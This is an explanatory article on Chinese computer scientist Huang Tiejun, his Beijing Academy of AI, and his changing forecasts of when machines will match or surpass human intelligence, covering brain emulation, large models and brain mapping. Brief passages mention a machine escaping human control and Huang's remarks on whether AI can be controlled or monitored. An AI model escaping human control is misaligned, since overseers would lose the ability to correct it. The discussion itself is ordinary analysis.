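# Huang Tiejun on when AI will match and surpass human intelligence

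## Who is Huang Tiejun, and what can "AGI" mean in his statements?

Huang Tiejun (黄铁军, born 1970) is a Chinese computer scientist, a professor at Peking University and the chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI, 智源研究院), a nonprofit institute that built some of China's first large language models. Since 2015 he has predicted in papers, talks and interviews when machines will match or exceed human intelligence. Many of these statements concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that can do the wide range of intellectual tasks people can do. Huang has sometimes used the term differently, as have others, so readers need to know which kind of machine he meant to interpret a year he gives for AGI.

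### Career and the Beijing Academy

Huang came to the subject from machine vision and brain-inspired computing, which he worked on well before language models. Peking University's *Tiejun Huang* lists a doctorate in pattern recognition from 1998, after degrees in computer application and industrial automation. An older biography, Peking University's *HUANG Tiejun*, lists his main subjects as image recognition and video coding (compressing video for storage and transmission) and describes him as head of the computer science department. The newer page names visual information processing and brain-inspired intelligence instead. His laboratory's page at Peking University lists work on brain-like neural networks that use little energy and a 2024 study of artificial light receptors implanted in blind mice and monkeys.

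Beijing's science commission and Haidian District launched BAAI in November 2018, according to the Beijing Municipal Government. Huang became its first head at the unveiling on 14 November, as Peking University's *Professor Huang Tiejun becomes the first dean* (2018) records. English pages translate that post, 院长, as dean, president or director. Wang Zhongyuan succeeded him in February 2024, though the month comes from a minor website, LabIndex's *Wang Zhongyuan (王仲远)*. Huang is now chairman (理事长), a post Zhang Hongjiang held in 2019. It is unclear when Huang became chairman, and his university page still lists him as president.

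BAAI says its founding members include AI companies, universities and research institutes. In a 2025 interview summarised in Peking University's *Huang Tiejun* (2025), Huang described BAAI's job as "doing what universities can't do and what enterprises are reluctant to do." He explained in early 2026 that a professor may need a year to raise money and assemble a team, while companies prefer methods that someone else has already proved.

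Large language models were such a case. BAAI began work on them in 2020 and released its WuDao 1.0 system in March 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, according to *一场关于AI创新与未来的对话* (贾, 2026), a China Youth Daily report. *AI的下一场革命，智源“押注”世界模型* (罗, 2026), in the Beijing News, reports that so many leading figures of Chinese AI once worked at BAAI that people called it the field's Whampoa, after the academy that trained a generation of Chinese officers. By June 2026, BAAI's main research had moved on to world models, which Wang defines as models that predict the next physical state of a scene.

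The institute also holds an annual conference in Beijing, where Huang has made many of his remarks. More than 1,500 researchers came to the first, in October 2019. *2019北京智源大会在京开幕 中外学术大咖共话人工智能研究前沿* (2019), from the news site Huanqiu (环球网), reports that Huang wanted a place for calm, deep discussion during a boom. In-person attendance passed 10,000 in June 2026. Within two days at that conference, Huang talked on stage for nearly forty minutes with Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba Cloud, gave a prepared closing lecture at a forum on AI and neuroscience, and improvised answers to 24 questions from reporters.

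### What a forecast can be a forecast of

Someone who gives a year for human-level AI may be dating any of these:

- Passing the Turing test, in which a judge converses with a person and a machine and cannot tell which is which. The test concerns behaviour only.
- Doing most human tasks about as well as people do them. This is close to the ordinary meaning of AGI.
- Having self-awareness, so that the machine has some sense of itself as a separate thing. Nobody has an agreed test for it.
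- Exceeding people in some respects. Pocket calculators did this decades ago.
- Exceeding people in all respects, which on a strict reading includes physical skill as well as thought.

Even the second of these can be defined in more than one way. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports a loose definition of AGI as the ability to *learn* any intellectual task that a human can. Its *Summary of Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence* (a different institute from BAAI, despite the similar name) defines AGI as software that emulates or exceeds human cognitive ability on *most* tasks. A system could meet the second definition but not the first if it did most existing tasks well but could not learn a new one.

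Suppose an engineer named Lin tells one newspaper that AGI will arrive in 2030, meaning a program that does most office work as well as the average clerk. She tells another that AGI will arrive in 2060, meaning a machine that is aware of itself. She can hold both views at once because she is using "AGI" for two different things. For the same reason, if she gave only the 2060 date this year and only the 2030 date next year, she would not have changed her mind. To show a change of mind, one would need two different years for the same kind of AGI.

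In an early 2026 interview, translated as Geopolitechs' *BAAI Chairman Huang Tiejun*, Huang himself separates the Turing test, general ability and self-awareness, and his answer to whether AGI exists depends on which one the questioner means. He also has his own scale, which he presented at the 2024 conference and again in 2026, as 环球网's *2026智源大会闭幕,全景展现AI从数字世界迈向物理世界* (2026) reports. Machines are below people in cognition at Level 0 and above them at Level 1. Level 2 is superhuman ability in a physical body, which he expects around 2035. Consciousness comes at Level 3 and self-awareness at Level 4. At Level 5, AI goes beyond human knowledge and the design of the human brain.

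A real counterpart to Lin comes from the same conference, where Huang told reporters that robots might reach the level of people's everyday work in two or three years, according to 智东西's *70分钟深度对话黄铁军* (2026). That would be 2028 or 2029, well before 2035. The two dates are compatible because matching a person at ordinary physical work is easier than surpassing people at it.

The Chinese terms add some ambiguity. 通用人工智能 can mean AGI or merely "general purpose AI", and the translator of CSET's *Song-Chun Zhu* chose the latter. Huang and his co-authors also use 强人工智能, usually translated as "strong AI", as the equivalent of AGI, although philosophers often reserve "strong AI" for machines that really have minds. 意识, "consciousness", is even more ambiguous. According to Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an English-language survey of three scientists, a 2021 paper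 by Huang and six colleagues uses the word in one place for something like the ability to learn how to learn, and in another for whatever would lead a machine to escape human control.

### Two routes to the same goal

Huang has discussed two ways to reach AGI. One is to copy the brain. The other is to train very large neural networks on ever more data, using conventional computers.

The brain-imitation route starts from the neuron, a cell that collects electrical signals from other neurons and sends out a brief pulse, called a spike, when enough signals arrive close together. A synapse is the junction through which one neuron's spike affects the next neuron. Synapses differ in strength, and experience changes those strengths, which is a large part of how animals learn.

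A spiking neural network imitates the pulses as well as the connections. In a simple version, each artificial neuron keeps a running total, V. At every time step V shrinks by a fixed factor, and each spike that arrives then adds the strength of its synapse:

V(now) = λ × V(before) + the strengths of the synapses that have just carried a spike

When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and V returns to zero. In a neuron with λ = 0.5, a threshold of 1, and two synapses with strengths 0.6 and 0.5, V reaches 1.1 if both synapses carry a spike in the same step, so the neuron fires. If the stronger spike comes one step early, its 0.6 has shrunk to 0.3 by the time the other arrives, so V reaches only 0.8 and the neuron doesn't fire. The timing of spikes therefore carries information, and a neuron that receives no spikes requires almost no computation.

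Huang gave 智东西 and other outlets an example of why this might matter. In the dark, he said, a person can notice a flash of a single photon, which should set off one neuron that then sets off others. A robot with an ordinary camera takes in about thirty images a second, each with a million pixels, so it processes thirty million pixel values a second even when nothing moves. BAAI has a chip and camera modelled on the primate retina that need computation only where and when the light changes.

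On an ordinary computer, a spiking network runs as a program, and much of the machine's work is moving numbers between memory and processor. A neuromorphic chip has circuits that behave as neurons and synapses, and it stores the strength of each connection near the circuits that use it. The full plan is to map a brain's neurons and connections, reproduce them in such hardware, and train the copy by letting it sense and act. Huang calls the result a brain-like machine, or neurocomputer.

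Copying the brain is attractive because it might work before anyone has a theory of intelligence. It is difficult because of the brain's scale and because nobody knows how much biological detail the copy needs. BAAI has built a digital version of the nematode *C. elegans*, with a simulated nervous system and body, but the real worm has 302 neurons and a person has roughly 86 billion. Huang was not the only one to take the idea seriously. *China's "New Generation" AI-Brain Project* (Hannas and Chang, 2021) describes a state-backed Chinese plan to seek breakthroughs in AI by modelling human cognition.

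The large-model route borrows far less from biology. Its artificial "neurons" pass on ordinary numbers, not spikes, and its usual design is the Transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. A program first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a list of numbers. The Transformer then adjusts each list to the context, through a step called attention. Older systems gave "bank" much the same list whether the text was about rivers or money. For each token, the model computes a query (roughly, what information is relevant to this token), a key (what other tokens' queries are compared with) and a value (the information to pass on). It compares one token's query with the keys of other tokens, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and mixes the values in those proportions. The model repeats this over many layers, alternating with other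 calculations, so the list for a pronoun can include information from a name several pages back.

Huang's example is the eighteenth-century novel *Dream of the Red Chamber*, where the meaning of a clue may become clear dozens of chapters later. In the Geopolitechs translation, he says a Transformer can work out how any two characters in the book are related. This is true only if the whole book fits within the text the model can process at once. Even then, in GPT-type models, each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it.

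The model learns through next-token prediction, also called autoregressive training. Given the opening of a text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training penalises it by −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If the text reads "the capital of France is" and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.7, the penalty is about 0.36; at 0.1 it is about 2.3. The training program then adjusts the model's weights slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Huang argues that such a simple exercise can produce intelligence because every intelligent system uses the past to infer the future. The tokens don't have to be words. BAAI's Emu3 model applies the procedure to text, images and video, and in a modified version to a robot's movements.

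Huang describes both routes in the same terms. He says that in biology "structure determines function", with DNA laying down the body and brain. But function also shapes structure, since evolution and experience change the body and brain. In his 2026 lecture, the Transformer corresponds to the inherited structure, and training on data corresponds to experience. Both routes need structure and experience, and they differ mainly in whether the structure comes from a brain or an engineer. Huang can therefore praise large models and still want a more brain-like successor to the Transformer, as he did in that lecture.

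### How good is the record?

The best evidence of Huang's personal opinion is what he has published in Chinese under his own name, beginning with a 2015 article on machines that might equal the brain. There he chose the words, defined the target and gave his reasons. The 2021 paper is weaker evidence because it has seven authors and, in Logogram's judgement, a rambling argument, so a reader cannot safely attribute any one sentence to him.

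Chinese talks and interviews come next. They are more numerous and more recent, but most reach the reader through an editor. 智东西 says it revised his answers without changing their meaning. The 环球网 account of his scale is a reporter's paraphrase, and one clause on Level 2, read literally, means that humans would exceed their own ability to control the machines. He presumably meant that the machines would exceed it. The setting also matters. On stage on 12 June 2026, he said that words like "control" and "ensure" were unrealistic for AI. The next day he assured reporters that robots would have to stay within a framework of rules and that people could monitor and correct them throughout. He may have been thinking of a future society full of AI agents in the first case and of present-day robots in the second. Either way, one improvised sentence is weak evidence of what he believes.

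English versions of Huang's statements are useful but need checking. Bit Wise (2024), a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, observed that Chinese media quickly translate what Western figures say about AI governance, while English-speaking audiences seldom engage with Chinese figures, so readers who don't know Chinese depend on a few translators. The Geopolitechs text is a full interview that Huang gave to The Intellectual (知识分子), a nonprofit Chinese platform. Even there, the interviewer's wording differs from Huang's. The interviewer credits him with calling next-token prediction "the only path toward AGI", but in his own answers Huang says that it leads to AGI and that it is the only universal path for handling every kind of data.

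A summary that gives a single date for "AGI" hides differences in what Huang means by the term. Logogram concludes that his date for AGI has stayed near 2045 since 2015. But the 2024 remark it cites describes machines that perceive as people do, can do anything people can, and run orders of magnitude faster. Such machines would far exceed a definition of AGI as the ability to do most human tasks.

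Huang's public statements may not reflect what he believes. BAAI depends on government support, and Logogram notes that prominent people in China generally avoid contradicting Party guidelines and sometimes repeat a message they have been told to promote. But experts have considerable room to speak for themselves where the leadership has not settled on a position, as seems to be the case with the timing of AGI. Geopolitechs' *What is AGI* describes official Chinese statements on AGI as more cautious than the American debate. At BAAI's own 2019 conference, Li Meng, a vice-minister of science, said that strong AI was still rather distant and warned against mistaking the future for the present. Huang probably would not have volunteered dates if he were only repeating the government's line.

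Logogram also suspects that some Chinese experts talk about advanced AI to look farsighted, and thinks this is most likely among those whose interest is recent and shallow. Huang's interest is neither recent nor shallow. He was writing about the subject three years before BAAI existed, mostly in Chinese and for Chinese readers. He ended the 2015 article with a classical Chinese translation of Alan Turing's remark that we can see only a short distance ahead, but can see plenty there that needs to be done. He was still quoting it in June 2026.

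Institutional interest is the larger worry. When Huang says that next-token prediction leads to AGI, he is also recommending the method his institute chose for Emu3, and a publicly funded institute has reason to present its chosen method as the right one. His dates seem safe to read as his own opinion, but his confidence in BAAI's current method deserves more skepticism.

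## What did he forecast before ChatGPT, and on what grounds?

Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Huang expected that machines would match the human brain by copying it and that this would take a few decades. He gave estimates in a newspaper article in 2015, a paper of his own in 2017 and a review with two colleagues in 2019.

### The 2015 article

*China Reading Weekly* (中华读书报) ran the article on 7 January 2015 under the headline "Can humans create a 'super brain'?" (人类能制造出"超级大脑"吗). Logogram reports two forecasts from that year, that people would know by 2025 whether machines could surpass them and that AGI would arrive around 2045. These are compatible if 2025 was the date for knowing whether such a machine is possible and 2045 the date for building one.

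Huang's recollection supports the later date. In a talk published by Peking University National School of Development (2026), he says that the article put AGI at about 2045 and came out during a high-level AI meeting. Half the experts polled there expected AGI before 2045 and half expected it later. He doesn't name the meeting, but it was probably the one that the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, held in Puerto Rico from 2 to 5 January 2015. So 2045 was the experts' median guess, and Huang may have adopted it without deriving it himself. The date was already familiar because the futurist Ray Kurzweil had picked it for his "singularity" ten years earlier.

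In the same talk Huang defines AGI as a self-aware machine that has every human ability and is far more intelligent than people. He gave that definition eleven years after the article, so it is only indirect evidence of what he meant in 2015. But a "super brain" that matches or surpasses the human brain sounds like the same kind of machine.

According to Logogram, Huang saw no fundamental barrier to such a machine, whether engineers approximated the brain in hardware or in software. He expected progress from reproducing the brain's functions and from the growing supply of training data. He also noted that electronic parts outperform living tissue, and that machines can work without rest, cooperate in any number and improve their own design. These advantages are reasons to think a machine would surpass people once it had matched them, but they don't help predict when it would match them. Huang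 based that prediction on the exponential pace of technology.

Logogram leaves readers to decide whether the 2025 prediction came true. The prediction was about half right. By 2025 people had much better evidence that machines could outdo them. But that evidence came from large language models, which nobody had built by copying a brain, and experts still disagreed about what it proved.

### Build first, understand later

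Huang made the engineering case in *Imitating the Brain with Neurocomputer* (2017), where he included self-awareness in his definition of AGI. His estimate was "dozens of years", probably a translation of 几十年 ("several decades"). That could mean 2045 or much later.

His main argument was that engineers should not wait for a theory of intelligence. Huang, Yu and Liu (2019) set out this argument more fully in *类脑机的思想与体系结构综述*, a review of brain-like machines. They rejected the common assumption that one must understand intelligence before building it, because it makes an engineering problem depend on solving a harder scientific one. They argued that a brain's function comes from its structure, which is finite, however complicated. Scientists can measure neurons and synapses without knowing how thought arises from them, and engineers can then build a machine with the same structure and train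 it until it behaves intelligently. Understanding would come afterwards, and the machine should make it easier, since researchers can examine an artificial brain more freely than a living one.

The engineering has three steps: simulate the brain's structure, make devices that behave more and more like real neurons and synapses, and then surpass the brain's function. Huang and his co-authors found the same steps in Beijing's 2015 brain-science programme. The idea of training the resulting machine goes back to Alan Turing, who proposed in 1950 building a machine like a child's brain and then educating it.

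The authors' best example of building something before understanding it was deep learning. Its designers knew the structure of their networks and could see that the networks worked, but couldn't explain why. Huang's 2017 example was the Wright brothers, who flew in 1903 without a complete theory of flight.

The Wright brothers are a good example of building before understanding, but a poor example of copying. They tested about two hundred small wing shapes in a wind tunnel and worked out which features of a bird they needed. They kept the curve of the wing and left out feathers and flapping. Nobody has worked out which features of the brain are needed, so anyone copying it has to reproduce nearly everything or guess what to leave out.

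### Why not use an ordinary computer?

Huang and colleagues thought conventional computers were poorly suited to neural networks. A brain doesn't separate memory from processing as these computers do, and its neurons all work at once. They likened neural networks to parasites and thought the networks ran on ordinary computers only because nobody had developed good artificial neurons and synapses.

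According to the review, a human brain has about a hundred billion neurons and a hundred trillion synapses. By the review's figures, simulating it in real time, even with very simple spiking neurons, would take about 100 copies of TaihuLight, a Chinese supercomputer that was the world's fastest from 2016 to 2018. One TaihuLight draws about 15 megawatts, so a hundred would draw about 1.5 gigawatts, more than most nuclear reactors produce. Huang estimates that the human eyes and brain need twenty or thirty watts.

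Supercomputers have become faster since then. TaihuLight ran at about 93 petaflops (93 million billion calculations a second), while El Capitan, an American machine, reached about 1,800 petaflops in 2025. Five El Capitans would roughly match the hundred TaihuLights in raw speed. But the authors worried even more about communication. They estimated that the brain handled ten times as many messages per second as the fastest supercomputer of 2019, counting each spike that passes between two neurons as a message.

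They also considered the usual artificial neuron too crude, and concluded that stronger intelligence needed a more complex and detailed network, with biology as the most direct blueprint. The artificial neuron descends from a 1943 model in which a neuron is either on or off. Biologists describe a real neuron with differential equations for the electric currents across its membrane, and the brain has hundreds of types of neuron.

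That conclusion now looks mistaken, because large language models acquired broad abilities with simplified neurons and conventional chips, and Huang himself later endorsed them as a route to AGI. His complaint about energy looks stronger, since AI companies worked around the problem largely by buying more electricity.

The review also raises a more ambitious objection, that ordinary computers may be limited in principle in a way that brains are not. In 1936 Turing described an idealised computer, now called a Turing machine, and showed that there are problems it can never solve. Huang and his co-authors argue that a Turing machine printing the digits of the binary number 0.1111…, with endless ones, will never discover that it equals 1, whereas people invented the idea of a limit and can already see that it does.

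The example doesn't work. A proof-checking program on an ordinary computer can verify the equality from the definition of a limit, much as a student would. No Turing machine can decide for *every* pair of digit-printing programs whether their outputs are equal, but nobody has shown that people can do that either.

A better argument comes from the computer scientist Wolfgang Maass, whose work the review describes. Maass proved that a spiking network can do anything a Turing machine can, by storing information in the timing of spikes. Suppose two groups of neurons fire in a regular rhythm, one slightly behind the other. The size of the delay can hold a whole string of bits b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on:

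delay = b₁/2 + b₂/4 + b₃/8 + …

The string 1, 0, 1 gives a delay of 0.625 of some fixed unit. To put another 1 at the front, the network halves the delay and adds a half, which gives 0.8125, the delay for 1, 1, 0, 1. Because a delay could in theory take any value, one delay could hold infinitely many bits, and the network could do things that no Turing machine can.

Real neurons aren't precise enough for this. To store fifty bits, the network would have to control the delay to about one part in a million billion, and the slightest noise would wipe out the later bits. Elsewhere, the review describes noise as useful in brain-like machines because it helps a network explore possible solutions. These two arguments conflict, because a noisy network can't have unlimited precision. The review leaves open whether such machines can exceed Turing's limit, but the forecast doesn't depend on the answer,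 since a machine could match the brain without exceeding that limit.

### The twenty-year estimate

In 2019, Huang and his co-authors expected that within about twenty years, or by about 2039, scientists would finish detailed maps of the human brain and of the animal brains they study most, and neuromorphic devices would mature. They expected that engineers would then be able, within the same period, to build a machine close to the brain in structure and far beyond it in performance.

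Huang based the "far beyond" on the speed of electronics. A cell in a primate's retina fires at most a few dozen times a second, while the retina-like chip that his group built could fire 40,000 times a second and "read" the lettering on a spinning blade. He concluded that once a machine has a human function, it will soon perform it hundreds or thousands of times better. The inference is stronger for eyes than for brains. Speed directly improves what an eye can see, but a brain that learns by acting in the world still has to wait for the results of its actions, unless engineers train it in a simulation.

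The twenty-year estimate is for the brain-like machine, which the authors call a *physical platform* for AGI. Someone would still have to train it. If the hardware arrived in 2039 and training took several years, AGI would arrive around 2045. The 2019 estimate therefore need not be earlier than the 2015 one, though the authors don't make this calculation themselves.

Brain mapping has progressed, but much too slowly for the forecast. The review cites a 2016 workshop whose participants hoped to map the brains of the fruit fly, zebrafish, mouse and marmoset within ten years. The first of these maps came in 2024, when the FlyWire project published the wiring of an adult fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Tracing the neurons through images from 2018 took years, even with AI doing much of the work. In 2025, a year before the workshop's deadline, the MICrONS project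 published a map of about one cubic millimetre of mouse brain, roughly a five-hundredth of the whole.

A human brain is far larger. In 2024, researchers at Harvard and Google published a reconstruction of about one cubic millimetre of human cortex, and the images alone took up 1.4 petabytes, or 1.4 million gigabytes. A whole brain is roughly 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so images of it at the same resolution would take up about 1.7 million petabytes. Better AI could greatly speed up the tracing but would less easily speed up the slicing and scanning, so a complete human map by 2039 looks unlikely.

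The hardware part of the forecast has done better. The first two machines below appear in the review by Huang and colleagues. Zhejiang University unveiled the third, Darwin Monkey, in August 2025.

| System | Neurons | Synapses | Share of the human brain's synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrueNorth, one IBM chip (2014) | 1 million | 256 million | 0.0003% |
| BrainScaleS, Heidelberg (2016) | 4 million | 1 billion | 0.001% |
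| Darwin Monkey (2025) | 2 billion | 100 billion | 0.1% |
| Human brain | 100 billion | 100 trillion | 100% |

Darwin Monkey has about 2% of the human brain's neurons but only 0.1% of its synapses, because its neurons average fifty connections each, compared with a thousand or more in the brain. Fifty Darwin Monkeys would have enough neurons but only a twentieth of the synapses. Matching the synapses would take a thousand Darwin Monkeys. At about two kilowatts each, they would draw about two megawatts, which is far more than a brain uses but modest for a data centre.

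Closing that thousandfold gap in one machine by 2039 would require doubling the number of synapses about every 17 months. Between BrainScaleS and Darwin Monkey, the number doubled about every 16 months. Two machines of different designs are weak evidence of a trend. The hardware could still plausibly be ready on time, but its builders wouldn't have a human brain map to copy into it.

The review had expressed hope of reaching this goal sooner. The BrainScaleS team planned to build a machine with at least 500 silicon wafers by 2022, with neurons that ran ten thousand times faster than biological ones. The review concludes that 500 million such neurons could simulate a human brain in real time, presumably because each fast neuron could stand in for many slow ones. But faster neurons don't reduce the number of synapse strengths a machine has to store. At 50 million synapses per wafer, 500 wafers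 would have held 25 billion, or 1/4,000 of the number in a human brain.

### Would a copied brain be intelligent?

Even an accurate copy might not think. In *脑科学研究的三大发展方向* (蒲, 2019), published the same year as Huang's review, the neuroscientist Poo Mu-ming (蒲慕明), whose experiments on synapses the review cites, said that scientists understood individual nerve cells well but knew very little about the brain's network as a whole. The president of Zhejiang University made a similar point in an article for Huanqiu, writing that scientists know a good deal about how neurons encode and transmit information, but not how that information gives rise to perception, emotion, decisions or language.

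Huang could accept all this and say it is why he wants to copy the brain before explaining it. The harder problem for him is how much detail to copy. In 2009 IBM researchers ran a simulation on the scale of a cat's brain, with more than eight trillion synapses, but it did nothing that a cat does. Henry Markram, who was simulating a small piece of rat cortex in much finer detail, publicly called IBM's claim a hoax because its neurons were so simple. Markram's own model reproduced a rhythm found in living brains, which is some evidence that realistic structure produces realistic activity, though a rhythm is far from intelligence. Chinese researchers have since simulated a whole mouse brain with 71 million neurons in 213 regions, according to the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences (UCAS). The number of neurons was about right, but no one had a complete map of a mouse's synapses to show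 how to connect them.

Wiring diagrams also leave out the strength of each connection. Huang proposes to find those strengths by training, and his best evidence is the digital worm that BAAI finished in June 2022. Biologists had long known how the real worm's neurons connect, but could not measure how strongly. In the talk that Peking University National School of Development published, Huang says his team put the simulated worm in simulated liquid and trained it with methods borrowed from large models. It learned to swim, and when the team added food, it followed the smell. Huang says that its behaviour closely resembled a real worm's and that nobody has explained why.

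The simulated worm is good evidence that engineers can build a working copy without measuring everything. It is weaker evidence that the copy works as the animal does, since many different sets of connection strengths could make a simulated worm swim towards food. Training also played a larger role than the phrase "copying the brain" suggests. The wiring came from biology, but the behaviour had to be learned, and the more training can supply, the less engineers need a biological map.

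Other Chinese researchers draw on the brain without trying to reproduce it. Zhang Xu, who heads a research institute in Guangdong, said in *《环球时报》专访广东省智能科学与技术研究院院长张旭* that brain-like intelligence borrows the brain's structure and working principles and is more than simple imitation. That approach doesn't need a complete map of the brain, but researchers must work out which principles matter, which is the problem Huang had hoped to postpone.

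### The 2021 paper on AGI risks

In 2021 Huang and six colleagues published a paper on technical countermeasures for the security risks of AGI. They recommended research on understanding and controlling AI systems, along with common standards for the systems' design, training and data. Logogram discusses the paper at length and mentions no date for AGI. The recommendations make sense whether AGI is ten years away or forty, provided it is possible and might arrive before the safeguards do.

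Huang and his co-authors were less committed to copying the brain than he had been in 2019. They wrote that AGI should be based on meta-learning, in which a system learns how to learn. Engineers can pursue that in ordinary software. The co-authors brought up brain copying when discussing how to give AGI human values. They first proposed using evolutionary algorithms, which generate many variants of a program and keep the best, but then called this extremely difficult and concluded that only emulating a whole brain could reproduce the human system of values. Huang may not have written either passage, but he put his name to a paper in which AGI no longer had to begin with a copied brain.

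## What did he say between ChatGPT and the end of 2025?

In 2024 Huang said that in twenty years machines would be able to do anything people can, and do it far faster. In 2023 he had signed a public call for a pause in training the most powerful AI models, and in 2025 he claimed that this call had held back GPT-5.

### The pause letter

The call was an open letter that the Future of Life Institute published on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Its signatories asked AI laboratories to pause training of anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to use the time to agree on safety rules. Logogram reports that Huang was one of them. The institute probably also held the 2015 meeting where half the experts expected AGI before 2045.

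His signature suggests that he thought stronger models might be dangerous enough to justify a delay, but we can't infer from it when he expected AGI. The letter covered present worries, such as propaganda and lost jobs, as well as the fear that machines might eventually replace people, and the signatories disagreed about how close that was. The psychologist Gary Marcus, for example, signed even though he doubted that language models were anywhere near AGI.

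Huang was also concerned about harm that doesn't require AGI. According to Logogram, he distinguishes risks that arrive suddenly and alarm everyone at once, like the first atomic bomb, from risks that build up slowly and are hard to measure, like pollution from chemical fertiliser. He counts the flood of poor-quality text from language models among the slow risks. Someone who expected AGI in 2045 could still want to limit that harm in 2023.

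BAAI gave up little by signing. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had named it as a front-runner alongside OpenAI and DeepMind (Cheng, 2023, *Large models to be key infrastructure in future*), but it had no model as strong as GPT-4, so a pause would have stopped OpenAI from advancing while BAAI caught up. A signature from someone at OpenAI would have been a clearer sign of alarm.

BAAI invited speakers from both sides of the argument to its conference that June. China Policy's *Beijing Academy of AI annual conference* describes a particular focus on AI risks and ethics, with talks by Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, and Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google the month before to speak freely about AI's dangers. Synced's *Forefront Dialogues With AI Luminaries Sam Altman, Yann LeCun, and Geoffrey Hinton* (2023) also features LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who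 had opposed the pause. Altman, whose company had the most to lose from a pause, told the audience by video that making advanced AI safe would take the best minds from around the world, including China's.

At the same conference, BAAI released WuDao 3.0, a family of models that included Aquila for text and Emu for images. Huang thus supported a pause at the frontier while building large models in China. The release didn't break the terms of the letter, since Aquila was much weaker than GPT-4.

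### What machines already did better

In 2023 Huang said that AI had already passed people in some respects. Logogram gives two of his examples: AI can use sensors more precise than human sense organs, and a large language model has more general knowledge than any one person.

Huang had made much the same point about sensors in 2015, and his laboratory's retina-like chip illustrated it. Sensors are the less impressive of his two examples, because thermometers and telescopes outperformed human senses long before anyone connected them to an AI system.

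The example of knowledge was new. Meta trained its Llama 2 model, released in July 2023, on two trillion tokens, or about 1.5 trillion words. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours every day would need about 34,000 years to finish. A model retains only part of its training text, but enough to answer questions in far more fields than anyone could study.

Huang compared the model with any *individual*, and that comparison holds up well. In 2023, the best model knew more than any single person but not quite as much as a group of experts from different fields. GPT-4 scored about 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects from law to physics. Ordinary people had scored about 35%, and the test's designers estimated that specialists, each answering in their own field, would score about 90%.

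He also thought speed mattered. Logogram quotes him, without giving a date, as saying that "the scary thing about AI" is that it learns almost everything there is to learn and runs "thousands of times faster than us". That figure was about right for reading, since people read about four words a second and a large model can take in thousands. It was too high for writing, at least in 2023, when GPT-4 produced perhaps fifteen words a second, compared with one or two for a good typist.

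This describes machines that were superhuman in some respects but still well short of people in others, such as handling unfamiliar objects or learning a new job over several months. None of it amounts to a date for AGI.

When Cheng interviewed him for China Daily in July 2023, Huang talked about large models much more calmly. He expected them to become infrastructure for all of society, "just like water, electricity and coal". He compared them to power generation and said they would keep improving for decades. He thought no company would be able to keep a monopoly and that competitors would gradually learn to cooperate.

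"Decades" here shouldn't be read as a forecast for AGI, because a technology can cross an important threshold early in a long period of development. Power stations were useful in the 1880s, and engineers are still improving them. Still, a utility is something that people own and switch on, which is hard to reconcile with the machines Huang described a year later.

### Twenty years

Huang was BAAI's chairman by June 2024, when he presided over the opening of that year's conference (Synced, 2024). He presented his scale of AI levels there.

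Also in 2024, he predicted that in twenty years AIs would "perceive the world like humans", be able to do anything humans can do, and be "orders of magnitude faster than us" in performance, in Logogram's translation. He then asked what would be left for people to do (还要我们干什么?). Logogram gives the year but not the occasion. His prediction implies a date of 2044, almost the same as the one he remembers giving in 2015.

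Machines could already have better sensors than people, as Huang had said in 2023, and still need another twenty years to perceive as people do, because sensing and perceiving are different. A camera can record a cup at the edge of a table in finer detail than an eye can. Perceiving the scene as a person does also means recognising that the cup is probably full, that it will fall if someone bumps the table, and that the child running towards it hasn't noticed it.

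Taken literally, "anything humans can do" is a very high bar. A machine that could prove theorems and run a company would still fail if it couldn't fix a leaking pipe in an old house. Robots that match people at everyday work, which in June 2026 Huang thought might be two or three years away, would meet only part of this standard. But he didn't mention self-awareness in the forecast, though he had included it in his 2017 definition of AGI. A machine could conceivably do everything people do without having any sense of itself.

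The claim about performance follows from his older argument about the speed of electronics. A person works about 2,000 hours a year. A machine a hundred times faster would do a year's work in 20 hours, and one a thousand times faster would do it in two. This could well happen for work that consists of reading, writing and calculating, but not for work that has to wait for physical or biological processes, such as concrete setting or patients in a clinical trial getting better or worse.

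Elsewhere Huang has suggested a partial answer to his question about what people would do. Logogram reports that he describes the "core mission" of AGI as guarding and expanding human civilisation. AGI would help people to deal with climate change and overcome the limits of the human body, and it would spread into space while humans "watch over" the Earth. He was less sure in 2015, when he wrote that it remained to be seen whether people would meet angels or devils.

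In his 2024 forecast, Huang also described what the machines would be able to do, but did not specify what they would be made of or how anyone would train them. In 2015, according to Logogram, he expected AGI to run on analog hardware, which uses continuously varying signals, as neurons do, instead of ones and zeros. By 2024 his institute had spent about four years on large language models, but the forecast is consistent with a copied brain, a large model or some mixture of the two. It therefore doesn't show whether he already expected large models to reach AGI, as he was arguing by early 2026.

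Other forecasts from China at about this time were mostly similar or earlier. A text from Zhang Yaqin's institute at Tsinghua University puts "true" AGI ten or perhaps even twenty years away, though it credits ChatGPT with being the first system to pass the Turing test. Zhang, a former president of the search company Baidu, did not expect chatbots alone to lead to true AGI. In a June 2024 paper, he wanted large models to extend to robots and vehicles, and then to living bodies and brains. Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the model developer 01.AI, thought in December 2024 that AGI was likely in seven years, or by about the end of 2031, as Sun (2024) reports in *AGI Likely to Occur in Seven Years, Says 01.Ai Founder Lee*. Huang's forecast of twenty years was for something well beyond AGI in the ordinary sense. His date for ordinary AGI would have to be earlier, so he might not have disagreed with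 Zhang.

### The 2025 interviews

In May 2025 Huang gave an interview to the Beijing News about BAAI's purpose. Peking University's summary of the interview contains no date for AGI. According to the summary, Huang said that science needs the inspiration of genius, while technology depends more on material resources and repeated trial and error. He wanted BAAI to do "0-to-1" work, meaning creating something that did not exist before.

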